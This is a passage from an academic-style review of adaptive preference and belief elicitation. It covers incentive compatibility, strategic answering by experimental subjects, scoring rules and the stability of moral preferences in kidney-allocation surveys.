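An experimenter also cannot use the theorem to work out how many questions to plan for, because its formula leaves out a constant factor and Echenique and Prasad report neither simulations nor an experiment with real subjects.

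For beliefs, paying from a fixed list looks better in several ways. With three states and ε = 0.05, an experimenter can find each state's probability by repeatedly halving a list of 29 sure amounts, which takes 15 questions in total. If the experimenter then draws a state and an amount from the full lists and pays the implied choice, monotonicity alone implies that the subject has no reason to lie. But the incentives are weaker. With two states and a $10 ticket, overstating the chance of rain by five points costs the subject 1.25 cents, compared with 3 cents under the spherical rule. Another advantage of Echenique and Prasad's algorithm is that the subject receives a bet she actually chose.

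### Asking for the belief directly

An experimenter who is willing to let subjects state probabilities doesn't need to ask the questions at all. Chambers and Lambert (2018), in *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, ask the subject for her belief, draw a simple decision problem at random, and make the choice that her stated belief implies. As with a price list fixed in advance, she can't gain by lying.

They use this idea to learn how much a person expects to find out, which pairwise bets on the final event can't reveal. Suppose two students think they have an even chance of passing a test. After taking it, one expects to be just as unsure, while the other expects to know the result. The experimenter offers each of them either $6 for sure or the right to choose, after the test, between a bet that pays $10 if they pass and one that pays $10 if they fail. The first student takes the $6 because they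 value that right at only $5, while the second values it at $10 and takes it. With enough choices of this kind, the experimenter can recover the whole distribution of beliefs that a student expects to hold after the test.

In their protocol, the student states this distribution before the test. The experimenter draws two amounts, A and B, uniformly between $0 and $1, and uses the stated distribution to calculate the value of an option to choose later between B and a ticket that pays $1 if she passes. If A is at least that value, the student gets A. Otherwise she gets the option. Stating the true distribution is strictly best. If the stated cumulative distribution is within ε of the true one everywhere, she loses at most ε²/2, so the incentive to be exact is as flat as under the spherical rule.

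This flatness causes trouble when an experimenter links two scoring rules. Suppose a student predicts before a test that she will later report a 50 percent chance of having passed, and the experimenter pays her by the quadratic rule for both the prediction and the later report. After the test she believes the chance is 70 percent. Reporting 70 costs her 0.2² = 0.04 on the prediction. Reporting 60 costs 0.1² on each rule, or 0.02 in total, so she expects to earn more by reporting 60. Chambers and Lambert show that this problem is general. A small lie costs almost nothing under the second rule but usually brings a larger gain under the first, so the payments for the two reports must depend on each other.

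Direct reports are also quicker. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) cites a finding by Atanasov and colleagues that people take twice as long to express beliefs through lists of binary choices as through other formats, such as text boxes, and are more likely to drop out of a survey. Chambers and Lambert argue that a subject who accepts that honesty is best only has to supply the information, without working through difficult choices. But she has to trust that it is best, whereas a subject who chooses between two bets can see what she would get from each.

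### Noise and measures of difficulty

*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) combines strategic behaviour with noisy data, but in a different setting, where applicants, for example for loans, alter the facts they submit to get a favourable decision. The learner can pay an expert to find out whether an applicant was really qualified. The algorithm consults the expert only about some of the applicants it rejects, because people who can't reach approval at an acceptable cost have no reason to alter anything. With d facts per applicant, the number of requests grows roughly as d ln(1/ε), even if a share of about ε of the labels contradicts the best possible rule. The expert always answers honestly, so the result doesn't show how to tolerate mistakes from a subject who may also lie.

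Echenique and Prasad leave open whether an experimenter could use a number like the VC dimension to determine how many questions incentive-compatible learning requires for a given family of preferences. Yan and Zhang (2024), in *The Human-AI Substitution Game*, give such a number for a related problem. A worker labels examples for a computer that will eventually replace her. She earns a fee per label, so she wants the computer to learn slowly. She may refuse to label an example but may not lie, and she gets nothing unless the computer can identify the correct rule in the end.

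Refusals can raise the number of labels needed from the order of log N to the order of N, where N is the number of examples. But the learner can also infer something from a refusal. Suppose there are five possible rules, and the worker refuses to label the only example that separates rule 1 from rule 2 and rule 3 from rule 4. Since she must leave the correct rule identifiable, it can only be rule 5. Yan and Zhang define the global identification cost as the number of labels a learner would need in the worst case, even with advance knowledge of how the worker would respond to every request. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer, and theirs needs at most about ln(number of rules) times as many. They also extend the analysis to workers who make mistakes. An experimental subject, by contrast, can lie, and her pay depends on which outcome she receives.

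For rankings of a finite number of objects, Kumar gives the exact number of menus needed, but only when the menus are fixed in advance. Whenever menus can reveal a subject's type and nothing more, exactly one list of menus does so without redundancy. That list also has the lowest cost, as long as adding a menu never lowers the cost. Finding a subject's favourite acceptable product among m products takes one menu containing all the products and the outside option. Finding all the acceptable products takes m menus, each pairing one product with the outside option.

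## Whether real subjects answer strategically, and whether sound incentives work in practice

A subject can gain 40 percent by lying in the three-question halving search, and at most 8 percent in a ten-question version of Ray's experiment. Both figures assume that she finds the best lie. Real subjects may not notice that they can steer the questions, may not see how, or may not want to. They may also misreport even when the payment rule rewards honesty.

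### Telling subjects that they can steer the questions

Ray argues that a subject will answer strategically only if three conditions hold. She must believe that later questions depend on her answers, she must be able to work out which false answers lead to better questions, and the gain must be worth the effort. One treatment of the BROAD experiment ensured the first condition. In the experiment, 27 subjects received ordinary instructions, and another 30 read an extra paragraph. It explained that an adaptive algorithm chose the first 30 questions, that subjects could in principle get better lotteries later by first picking ones they disliked, and that they were "free to do so". It did not explain how the algorithm worked.

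The informed subjects earned slightly less, $9.00 on average compared with $9.44. The mix of best-fitting theories did not differ significantly between the two groups. Simulated subjects who lie optimally answer like a different type early on and like their true type later, but Ray did not find this pattern in the real subjects' answers. Planning a lie should also slow people down at the start, but response times were similar in both groups. Afterwards, most subjects said they had not tried to manipulate the algorithm, and the few who had tried described no effective method.

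This is weak evidence, because the groups were small and earnings depended mostly on luck. Each subject took home the result of one risky choice, so earnings had a standard deviation of more than $9 in both groups. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the extra paragraph runs from a loss of about $5.40 to a gain of about $4.50, which is nearly half of average earnings. With groups this small, a standard test would detect a gain of 8 percent, or about 76 cents, only about 6 percent of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 2,400 subjects per group. Comparing the expected values of all the lotteries subjects chose, instead of the amounts they won, would remove much of the luck.

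The comparison of theories has a similar problem. Ray used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With samples of 27 and 30 subjects, that gap must reach about 36 percentage points to be significant. The test is also meant for ordered data, and the six theories have no natural order.

The one difference that stood out was that the algorithm classified more of the informed subjects as maximising expected value, and some of them said knowing about the algorithm had led them to choose that way. This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, telling subjects about the procedure changes the preferences the experimenter measures, even when nobody profits from the information.

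The response times and the sequence of types are more useful than the earnings because they use data from every question. But they would mainly detect a subject who lies skilfully and then stops. Someone who takes the riskier lottery throughout on a hunch would look like an honest person who enjoys risk.

### Complexity as protection

The informed subjects may have refrained from manipulating the algorithm simply because they could not work out how. To find the best lie, a subject would have to predict which of 31,626 questions would follow each of her answers, and thirty questions can produce more than a billion sequences of answers. Subjects spent about 28 seconds on each question, while a computer needed 20 seconds to choose one question by information gain and an average of 0.4 seconds with the faster version of the link-cutting method.

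*I Choose For You* (2026) cites the work on BROAD and DOSE as evidence that it is quite rare for subjects to change a first answer to influence later choices. It also appeals to isolation, the assumption that subjects treat each question as if it stood alone. But the support for isolation comes mainly from experiments in which answers did not affect later questions. Subjects there had no reason to look ahead, so their behaviour doesn't show what people do when looking ahead would benefit them.

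The speed of DOSE fits the view of Chapman and colleagues that manipulation is a minor concern, since two minutes for ten questions leave little time to plan strategic answers. The stability of its estimates over six months does not support this view, because a person who manipulates the same way both times also gives stable answers. DOSE questions are much easier to read than Ray's, so a respondent who turns down the sure amount might notice that the next offer is better.

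A subject in a halving search would almost certainly notice the pattern, and if the experimenter runs several searches for different lotteries, the subject can apply what she learned in the first search to the later ones.

We can learn little from existing surveys about how many people would answer strategically. Chapman and colleagues mention the staircase method of Falk and co-authors as a well-known procedure that repeatedly divides the range of possible values. But Falk and co-authors asked hypothetical questions, so their respondents had nothing to gain by choosing answers to influence later questions.

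A direct test would be cheap. Two groups could go through the same search for the value of a 3/8 chance of $8, knowing exactly how the search works. The experimenter would pay one group for a question it had answered and the other for a row drawn from the complete list. Only the first group would have a reason to turn down $4 when they preferred it to the lottery. Suppose 15 percent of people prefer the lottery to $4, a fifth of the others in the first group lie, and everyone gives the answer they didn't intend 10 percent of the time. About 36 percent of the first group and 22 percent of the second would then turn down $4, and 170 subjects per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Ray's treatment seems to be the closest to this test so far in an adaptive preference experiment.

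### When the right lie is easy to guess

People can answer strategically when they have a good idea of which way to lie. In *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023), subjects answered survey questions about their attitudes to risk, and the answers affected the price they would face for a lottery. Appearing cautious should lower the price, because cautious people are willing to pay less. Compared with people whose answers were used only to train the pricing model, these subjects were more inclined to say that they would give up gains for security.

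Seven of the ten risk questions showed at least one sign of manipulation, meaning a significant difference in the mean, variance or distribution of the answers. With three tests per question at the 5 percent level, chance alone would produce such a sign in one or two questions, so the result is hard to dismiss as chance. But on one question the answers moved in the direction that should raise the price, so people apparently tried to manipulate the model without always knowing how. Unlike in a paid adaptive experiment, the survey questions were fixed and carried no payment of their own, so lying cost nothing.

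Many people don't lie even when lying carries no penalty and clearly benefits them. In *Bringing It All Back Home*, Janas, Lozano and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to think of a number from 1 to 10, then showed each a random number and asked whether the two matched. Claiming a match raised the bonus from $10 to $20, and nobody could check the claim. If everyone were honest, about 10 percent would report a match. When the bonus was real, 31.4 percent did, which implies that about 24 percent of those without a match lied, assuming that nobody hid a real one. When the bonus was hypothetical, 18.6 percent reported a match, so about 10 percent of those without one made a false claim even though it earned them no money.

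By this measure, real money led another 14 percent of people to lie. The figure could be higher in an adaptive experiment, because a subject may see nothing dishonest in turning down $4. That is a choice from a menu, whereas claiming a match that did not occur is a lie about a fact.

### Incentives that reduce honesty

Subjects may answer untruthfully even when a payment rule gives them no reason to lie. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) propose two modest requirements for a payment rule. People who know more about the incentives should report more truthfully, and most people who choose directly among the possible payments should pick the one that is best for them in theory. They call a rule that meets such requirements behaviourally incentive compatible.

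They tested the binarized scoring rule, which many economists consider the best available method for eliciting beliefs. It is the quadratic scoring rule, but it pays subjects in chances of winning a fixed prize, here $8. If an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, a subject who reports this honestly has a 96 percent chance of winning if it happens and a 36 percent chance if it doesn't, or 84 percent overall. Reporting 50 percent gives her a 75 percent chance either way.

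Danz and colleagues told subjects the correct probability so that any untruthful report could be identified. The computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed the chance of red, for example 3 in 10. Subjects first had to report that chance. There were five groups of about 60 students, and each student did this ten times. All of them learned that accurate reports would maximise their chance of winning, but the groups received different amounts of further information.

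- The full-information group read how the rule worked, saw the two chances of winning for any report they considered, and received feedback after each round.
- The calculator group also had a tool that combined the two chances into one.
- The no-numbers group received only the assurance that accuracy was best.
- The feedback group started like the no-numbers group but saw the chances it had earned after each round.
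- The description group read how the rule worked but saw no numbers.

The table shows how often subjects reported something other than the number on the screen.

| Group | False reports, all cases | False reports when the true chance was not 50% | Of these, reports moved toward 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
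| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% |
| Description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |

The last column gives percentages of all reports in those cases, so 28.3 of the 52.8 percentage points in the first row were moves toward the middle.

Showing people their incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Only 15 percent of the full-information group reported the correct number every time, compared with 50 percent of those who saw no numbers describing their incentives. Several subjects said they liked having a 75 percent chance of winning whichever urn came up. This hedging lowers the total chance of winning, so it is not strategic in the sense of raising the expected payment. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who hedged.

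The feedback group's error rate rose as it saw more of the numbers, which confirms that the numbers cause false reports. Its results give less support to the idea that the numbers pull answers toward the middle. In the last two rounds, 27.5 percent of its reports in the uneven cases had moved toward the nearer extreme, and only 8.7 percent toward 50.

Danz and colleagues compare the groups to estimate what caused the full-information group's false reports in the uneven cases. About 38 percent would have occurred without any numbers and reflect the task itself, including confusion. Roughly 25 percent came from difficulty combining the two chances, and the remaining 37 percent from other features of the incentives. These shares are rough because the calculator's effect was only marginally significant.

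The mistakes also cost subjects little. The average false report was off by 17 percentage points, which reduced the chance of winning by about 2.8 points. That loss was worth 22 cents if the report counted for payment, or about 1.5 cents in expectation, because each report had a 1 in 15 chance of counting.

In a test of the second requirement, 162 people chose among 11 pairs of lottery tickets that offered the same chances as the scoring rule, without any mention of beliefs. They knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20 or 30 percent. At 20 percent, about half chose a pair that corresponded to a report closer to 50 percent, and at most 30 percent chose the best pair. This matters for Echenique and Prasad's algorithm for beliefs, in which subjects choose between bets built from a similar scoring rule. A subject who likes balanced bets would appear less certain than she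 is, even though she has almost nothing to gain by trying to influence which questions she is asked.

Such a bias can affect conclusions about other questions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on whether men are more confident than women that they will win a contest. When subjects saw no numbers, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than equally able women did. When subjects saw the numbers, the gap was 4 points and no longer significant. But with about 70 people in each version, the difference between the two gaps is not significant (p ≈ 0.16).

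Hiding the numbers would be an easy way to improve answers, and few subjects seem to mind. Only one of the 60 who could have asked for the exact payment rule at the end did so. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this remedy, because incentives that work only when nobody understands them have little to do with why economists pay for answers. They prefer coarser questions with starker incentives, such as whether a belief exceeds 30 percent, and mention asking a series of them, each chosen using earlier answers, for precision. Subjects would then again have an incentive to steer which questions they get, unless the experimenter also paid from a fixed list.

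Simply telling subjects that honesty pays best is useful here, too. An experimenter can say this truthfully if she draws the question to be paid from the complete list, but not if she draws it from only the questions asked in a halving search.

*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews many such experiments. It distinguishes indirect tests, which examine behaviour within a procedure, from direct tests, which examine how people respond to its incentives alone. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs fail, and that the incentives these methods use discourage truthful answers. Ray's treatment was an indirect test. A direct test of a halving search could show subjects the payments from each way of answering and let them pick one set of payments. If few picked the most profitable set, there would be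 less reason to fear strategic answers.

### Real consequences in adaptive product surveys

Researchers can use product surveys to check answers to adaptive questions against later behaviour. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues ran four experiments on pizzas, game consoles, food processors and fitness trackers, with about 1,150 participants in the survey groups. They compared fixed questions with adaptive ones, and hypothetical consequences with real ones, then tested how well the answers predicted a separate real choice.

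Only the food-processor experiment included all four combinations. The table shows the average share of choices that the survey predicted correctly in three tasks. Guessing would have been correct about 14 percent of the time.

| | Fixed questions | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 22.5% | 37.6% |
| Real consequences | 32.4% | 45.7% |

Adaptive questions and real consequences each improved the predictions, and neither reduced the benefit of the other. The other experiments had similar results. With fitness trackers, for example, real consequences raised the share of correct predictions in an adaptive survey from 36 to 45 percent.

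This is indirect evidence against widespread lying. In three of the experiments, participants in the paid adaptive groups could win the product that came first in their own knockout tournament, which gave some of them a reason to hunt for bargains. In the pizza experiment, the researchers even explained how the survey's stages depended on one another. If many participants had answered strategically, their answers should have predicted the separate choice worse than hypothetical answers did. But the comparison measures only the net effect, so greater care may have outweighed some lying.

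Strategic bias would be most likely to appear in price estimates, because a participant who hunts for bargains looks unwilling to pay. In the food-processor experiment, the average estimate of what people would pay was €169 in the paid adaptive survey and €193 in the hypothetical one. In the fixed surveys, it was €357 when paid and €370 when hypothetical. Most of the gap between adaptive and fixed surveys therefore exists even when nobody can profit from an answer. Real consequences lowered the estimate by €24 in the adaptive survey and by €13 in the fixed one. The extra €11 could reflect strategic answers, but it could as easily be noise.

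Participants also spent about 5 percent longer on each task when the consequences were real. The increase was largest, about 9 percent, in the first stage of the adaptive survey, where they configured their ideal product. The extra time there could reflect strategic answering, but it could also reflect honest participants taking more care because they realised that everything else depended on this stage.

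### What payment adds, and what it cannot fix

Real consequences seem to help mainly by making people pay attention. In the survey by Janas and colleagues, 2,000 participants had a 10 percent chance of receiving their earnings, and 1,000 answered the same questions hypothetically. Those who could earn money spent between a third and a half longer reading the instructions and solved about half a puzzle more in a nine-item reasoning test. Of those participants, 48 percent chose to compete against another participant for higher pay, compared with 57 percent of the hypothetical group. In six of 12 comparisons between groups, such as men and women or richer and poorer people, the paid and hypothetical answers led to different conclusions.

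None of these tasks measured risk attitudes, where the evidence on payment is still divided. Healy and Kagel describe unpaid reports of beliefs as noisier, with more default answers such as 50 percent. Payment thus makes answers more careful, but it also creates the temptation that raised the share of claimed matches from 18.6 to 31.4 percent.

Even large payments don't prevent confusion. Freeman, Kimbrough and colleagues (2018), in *Instructions*, had subjects play a simple computer game for 25 cents a minute. Subjects could switch once during the 30 minutes to a second task, which paid $7 in minute 22 and 20 cents at any earlier time. The instructions stated this clearly, and subjects practised and took a quiz. Nearly half still switched too early, which was worse than never switching. Giving subjects the quiz answers, combined with either paying for correct answers, repeating the instructions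 or handing out a printed copy, eliminated about half of these errors, but roughly a quarter of subjects still made a mistake that cost them almost $7.

### How large strategic error is beside confusion and noise

In complex adaptive experiments, strategic answers are probably a smaller problem than the errors that occur without any lying. Ray reports that when a hypothetical subject knew every future question and lied perfectly to maximise expected earnings, the method selected the wrong theory in 6.6 percent of cases, partly because of ordinary sampling error. Without any lying, it misclassified about 40 percent of the simulated followers of two of the six theories. Real subjects cannot lie that well, and they all make some mistakes.

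The comparison is less reassuring for a halving search. About 80 percent of Calford and Chakraborty's subjects repeated their answer when they saw an identical lottery question, which implies an error rate of about 11 percent if the mistakes were independent. A subject who values the lottery at $3 and turns down $4 by mistake then gives the same answers as a strategic subject. If most people value the lottery at less than $4, mistakes on the first question also push the average estimate up. Strategic answers would therefore distort the estimates more than these mistakes if more than about 11 percent of subjects gave them. This seems possible, since 14 percent of people in the number game lied only when it paid, but nobody has measured the share who answer strategically in a halving search.

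## Eliciting moral and social values that cannot simply be paid out

When an experimenter asks which of two patients should receive a kidney, the answer can't be carried out and doesn't affect the subject's pay. The subject therefore has no financial reason to lie, even if each question depends on earlier answers, but also none to answer carefully. The survey thus fails Healy's requirement that a truthful subject be strictly better off, and a slight wish to look generous or finish early may be enough to change the subject's answers. In the survey by Janas and colleagues, some people claimed a false match even for a hypothetical bonus.

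Experimenters can carry out some of the choices that subjects make about other people. For example, a subject can choose either a lottery or a sure amount for a stranger, and the experimenter then pays the stranger accordingly. This gives subjects a reason to choose well only if they care about the stranger.

### Giving up money for another person's lottery

In *I Choose For You*, Marina Agranov, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito have subjects give up some of their own money for a stranger's lottery or delayed payment. They use this method, which they call having "skin in the game", to test whether people are as cautious and patient for others as for themselves.

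The core of the design is three price lists. In the version with a 50 percent lottery, they work as follows.

1. The first list concerns only the subject's own money. The sure amount starts at $18 and falls by $1 per row, while the lottery's prize starts at $14 and rises by 50 cents. Suppose she is indifferent between $9 for sure and a 50 percent chance of $18.50.
2. The second list doubles the $9 and offers it to a stranger. It finds the amount y of her own money that she likes exactly as much as the stranger receiving $18.
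3. The third list doubles the lottery. It finds the amount z that she likes as much as the stranger having a 50 percent chance of $37.

If she has the same attitude to risk for herself and the stranger, and doubling the amounts doesn't change that attitude, then y equals z. If y is larger, she is more cautious for the stranger than for herself. Her generosity raises or lowers both y and z, so it doesn't affect which is larger. To study patience, the economists replace the lottery with a payment in 7 or 14 days.

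A fourth question asks for the costless choice, in which the subject states which sure payment to the stranger is as good as the stranger's lottery, with none of her own money involved. A fifth, which the economists reserved for testing predictions, sets her own money against the stranger's lottery in a new way. The five questions, asked about two lotteries and two delays, make 20 price lists. In March 2025, 300 American adults completed them online, and one in five received a bonus based on a randomly drawn row. The analysis excludes 33 people who picked a plainly worse option at least twice, leaving 267.

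The table compares the two methods for subjects who were not classified as selfish.

| Attitude to risk | Own money at stake, 50% lottery | Costless, 50% lottery | Own money at stake, 80% lottery | Costless, 80% lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious for the stranger | 45% | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| Equally cautious | 31% | 12% | 33% | 8% |
| More cautious for herself | 24% | 63% | 28% | 56% |

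The two methods give opposite answers to the main question. Earlier experiments with costless choices had also produced conflicting results on whether people take more or less risk for others.

Carelessness could explain part of the costless result. The middle row is $9 in the first list and $13 in the costless list, so a subject who clicked the middle of both would seem more cautious for herself than for the stranger without having thought about the stranger. The second and third lists have identical rows, so clicking the middle of both would make her look equally cautious for both people.

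The sacrifice may also distort answers. *I Choose For You* cites an experiment by Exley (2016) in which people used risk as an excuse for selfishness, giving less to a charity when the gift was uncertain. A subject who did the same here would ask for little money for herself in place of the stranger's lottery, and her selfishness would look like caution on the stranger's behalf.

The count of selfish subjects fits this explanation. The economists classify people as selfish if, in at least two of six questions, they prefer even the smallest amount of their own money to any payment to the stranger. In the questions about risk, 54 subjects (20 percent) were selfish, compared with 31 (12 percent) in those about delay. Of the 57 who were selfish in at least one of the two sets, 26 were selfish only in the risk questions and three only in the delay questions. However, the smallest amount was $1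 in the risk questions and 50 cents in the delay questions, so someone who valued the stranger's payment at 75 cents would also have counted as selfish only in the risk questions.

### From answers to parameters

The economists also estimate the exponent s separately for the subject's own money and the stranger's. The estimates are 0.62 and 0.55, which again suggests more caution for the stranger. But their fitted model has no parameter for how much the subject cares about the stranger. Suppose a subject's exponent is 0.62 for both people, and she values any payment to a stranger as much as two thirds of that amount paid to herself. Fitting the model to her answers in the risk lists gives a stranger's exponent between 0.52 and 0.55, so self-interest could produce the entire gap.

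The estimates for patience have the same weakness. The daily discount factor, which is the share of utility that remains after a day's delay, is 0.98 for the subject and 0.95 for the stranger. The direct comparison of y and z is better evidence, because generosity cancels out of it, and it shows no clear tendency to be less patient for others. Between 24 and 29 percent of subjects were less patient for the stranger, while 28 to 33 percent were less patient for themselves.

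The parameters estimated from costly choices predicted answers to the fifth question significantly better than those estimated from costless choices. *I Choose For You* treats this as an advantage of the new method. But the test favours that method, because the fifth question, like the second and third, asks subjects to trade their own money against a stranger's, and costless choices contain no information about that trade. Predicting a costless decision about a third person would be a fairer test.

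### Can subjects steer the later lists?

The design is adaptive because the stranger's payments in the second, third and fourth questions depend on the subject's first answer. The economists argue that subjects are unlikely to notice, because the computer transforms the amounts and mixes several versions of the questions. They add that the attitudes to risk and delay they measured for subjects' own money resemble earlier findings. They also appeal to isolation, which is weak support for an adaptive design.

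The payments provide a better defence. In the risk version, the amounts the subject can keep in the second and third lists run from $0 to $26 whatever she said before, so a selfish subject gains nothing by giving a false first answer. Only someone who cares about the stranger can gain, because the lie can increase what the stranger is offered.

A risk-neutral subject who values a dollar for the stranger at 50 cents is offered $18 for the stranger in the second list if she answers the first list truthfully. If she pretends to be indifferent between $15 for sure and a 50 percent chance of $15.50, the offer rises to $30. She loses some value in the first list and in the two with the stranger's lottery, but the four lists together are still worth about 73 cents more to her. Because each list has a 1 in 20 chance of counting and only one subject in five receives a bonus, her expected gain is about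 0.7 cents.

Such a lie would also make her look very fond of risk, but about three quarters of the subjects appeared risk averse, so strategic answers are a much smaller concern here than the excuse effect or the missing parameter. The instructions told subjects that it was in their best interest to answer truthfully, which is not quite correct for a generous subject. The economists mention that the Prince method, with its fixed set of possible payments, could remove the problem, but they leave this for later work.

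### Adaptive questions about moral trade-offs

Researchers cannot allocate real kidneys based on survey answers, so they usually describe two imaginary patients and ask who should get priority. They then estimate how much weight the respondent puts on features such as years of life gained or number of dependants. There are millions of possible comparisons, so adaptive questioning is attractive.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated respondents to see when active learning works. They compared randomly chosen questions with two adaptive methods, one based on information gain. Both adaptive methods learned faster than random questioning when preferences were stable and the model was right. They then ran simulations that violated these assumptions in several ways.

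- Some respondents changed their weights partway through. With five features and a change after 10 questions, the method based on information gain typically recovered and overtook random questions within another 10. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse.
- Others followed if-then rules, let one feature alter the importance of another, or used facts that the researcher had left out. The further they departed from the assumed model, the smaller the advantage of adaptive questions became.
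- Noise mattered less if the weights stayed fixed and only the final comparison was noisy. The method based on information gain then kept its advantage even with a lot of noise. If the weights themselves varied from question to question, adaptive questions were hardly ever better than random ones.

If the early answers came from weights the respondent no longer holds, an adaptive method spends its later questions in the wrong place.

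### People who change their answers

Real respondents do change their answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to compare kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks, repeating six of the comparisons in every session. In one hard case, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards.

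In the larger of two studies, only five of the 52 respondents never changed an answer. Respondents almost never changed their answers to the three easy cases, but in the three hard ones they departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time. At that rate, a person's two answers to the same hard case would differ about one time in five, roughly as often as Calford and Chakraborty's subjects changed their answers to identical lottery questions. Moral judgements may therefore be no less stable than paid choices between close alternatives.

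Slow answers were no more reliable than quick ones. The best predictor of a changed answer was how close the two patients were in the respondent's own estimated ranking. This complicates adaptive methods because close comparisons are also the most informative, so an adaptive survey concentrates on the questions that people answer least consistently.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found similar rates among 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often in difficult cases. The true rates may be higher, since 1,227 people had passed the attention checks and those who came back were probably more conscientious.

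The follow-up also fitted a separate decision rule to each session. Both the answers and the rules of 153 people were unstable. A model trained on their choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than one trained on those of the 147 steadiest respondents. Predictions for the unstable group also generally got worse as more time passed after the training session.

Some of the steadier respondents relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case their earlier answers are better, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later ones are. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations and suggest asking people for their reasons.

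The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train AI systems on human judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that in many domains people have no preference until someone asks. It reports that removing only the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harmfulness verdict on nearly one prompt in five.

### Looking for one number that isn't there

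A Bayesian method may assume a fixed parameter when the respondent doesn't have one. Suppose she treats a dependent child as worth either 4 or 12 extra years of life, with equal chances each time she is asked. The method assumes that her value is always 4 or always 12, and that she errs 10 percent of the time. She is repeatedly asked whether a parent should come before a childless patient who would gain 8 more years.

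Each answer shifts the odds by a factor of 9. After 20 questions, the answers have only an 18 percent chance of balancing exactly. Otherwise the method ends with odds of at least 81 to 1 for one of the two values, and which value it favors is random. A researcher who looked only at the final probabilities would think the survey had gone well, but repeating it on another day would reveal the problem.

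A respondent may also hold several values that she cannot trade off against one another. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) reviewed interviews with 20 people who had compared kidney patients aloud. Eighteen of them showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard. A survey that forces an answer records these choices the same way it records firm ones.

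In their simulations, respondents who could not decide tossed a coin, followed their most important value, or favoured the person most like themselves. These responses made the estimated weights wrong by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. A decision rule based on these weights lost at most 2.6 percent of the difference between the best and worst available choices on average, but in the worst single case it lost between 17 and 39 percent of the largest possible difference.

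Allowing people to say "I can't decide" helped considerably, because indecision shows that the competing considerations nearly balance. In one setting with a moderate amount of indecision, a learner that used these reports estimated the weights accurately after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its error was less than a tenth of the error from forced answers.

The simulated respondents reported indecision honestly, but real respondents might use the option to avoid thinking, since an unpaid survey doesn't penalize them for it. Nielsen and Rigotti's paid subjects rarely skipped a comparison, but unpaid respondents may skip more often.

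Other values apply only across several cases. Suppose a rule must favour either Ann or Bob in each of two cases. The respondent mostly wants each of them to be favoured once, but also has a slight wish to help Ann, who is a relative. When asked about one case alone, the respondent can't apply the wish for equality, because the right answer depends on the other case, and so names Ann both times. The researcher concludes that Ann should always win, which is almost the worst rule by the respondent's own standards. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such questions can reveal a value of this kind.

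One way around this is to ask about the results of a whole policy. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare national outcomes of heart allocation. Each option listed six figures, including years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the transplant rate among disadvantaged patients. Respondents could also answer "too close to call".

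The adaptive method needed about 40 questions per person. It assumes that each respondent adds up the six figures with fixed weights. It correctly predicted 76 percent of answers to ten further questions, or 80 percent excluding "too close to call" answers. For the 13 respondents who had explained their choices in writing, language models given the explanations did no better than the fixed weights.

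Fixed weights can describe much of what people say, even about a difficult moral question. The sample was small and came from academic communities, and the analysis left out people who quit early. Each person also answered only once, so the study can't show whether the weights would be the same a week later.

### Sacrifice as a measure of values

Choices that require a sacrifice are useful because they give subjects a reason to answer truthfully and carefully. Without a sacrifice, a selfish subject and a caring one can give the same answer, and neither loses anything by clicking at random. The amount a subject gives up also shows how strongly she holds a value, which a ranking of two patients does not.

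The objection is that moral judgements differ from self-interested choices. Keswani and colleagues describe moral preferences as concerning harm to others and meant to be impartial. Boerstler and colleagues deliberately asked respondents who should get the kidney, not whom they would give it to. Someone may firmly believe that one patient deserves it more and still be unwilling to pay a dollar to bring that about. A design based on sacrifice reveals nothing about her view, and dropping everyone like her may exclude the views of about a fifth of the sample.

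Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. Suppose two people care equally about an outcome, so each would give up the same amount of utility for it. If utility is the logarithm of wealth and a person with $1,000 would pay $10, a person with $10,000 would pay $100. Using these amounts to measure moral concern would imply that the richer person cares ten times as much.

This objection is weaker against the comparison of y and z, because one person's wealth affects both amounts. Sacrifice is therefore better suited to comparing one person's values with each other than to comparing people. Even then, the comparison is valid only if having to pay does not change the judgement, and Exley's result suggests that it sometimes does. An experimenter could check by giving subjects money they can spend only on others and seeing whether they still rank the options the same way.

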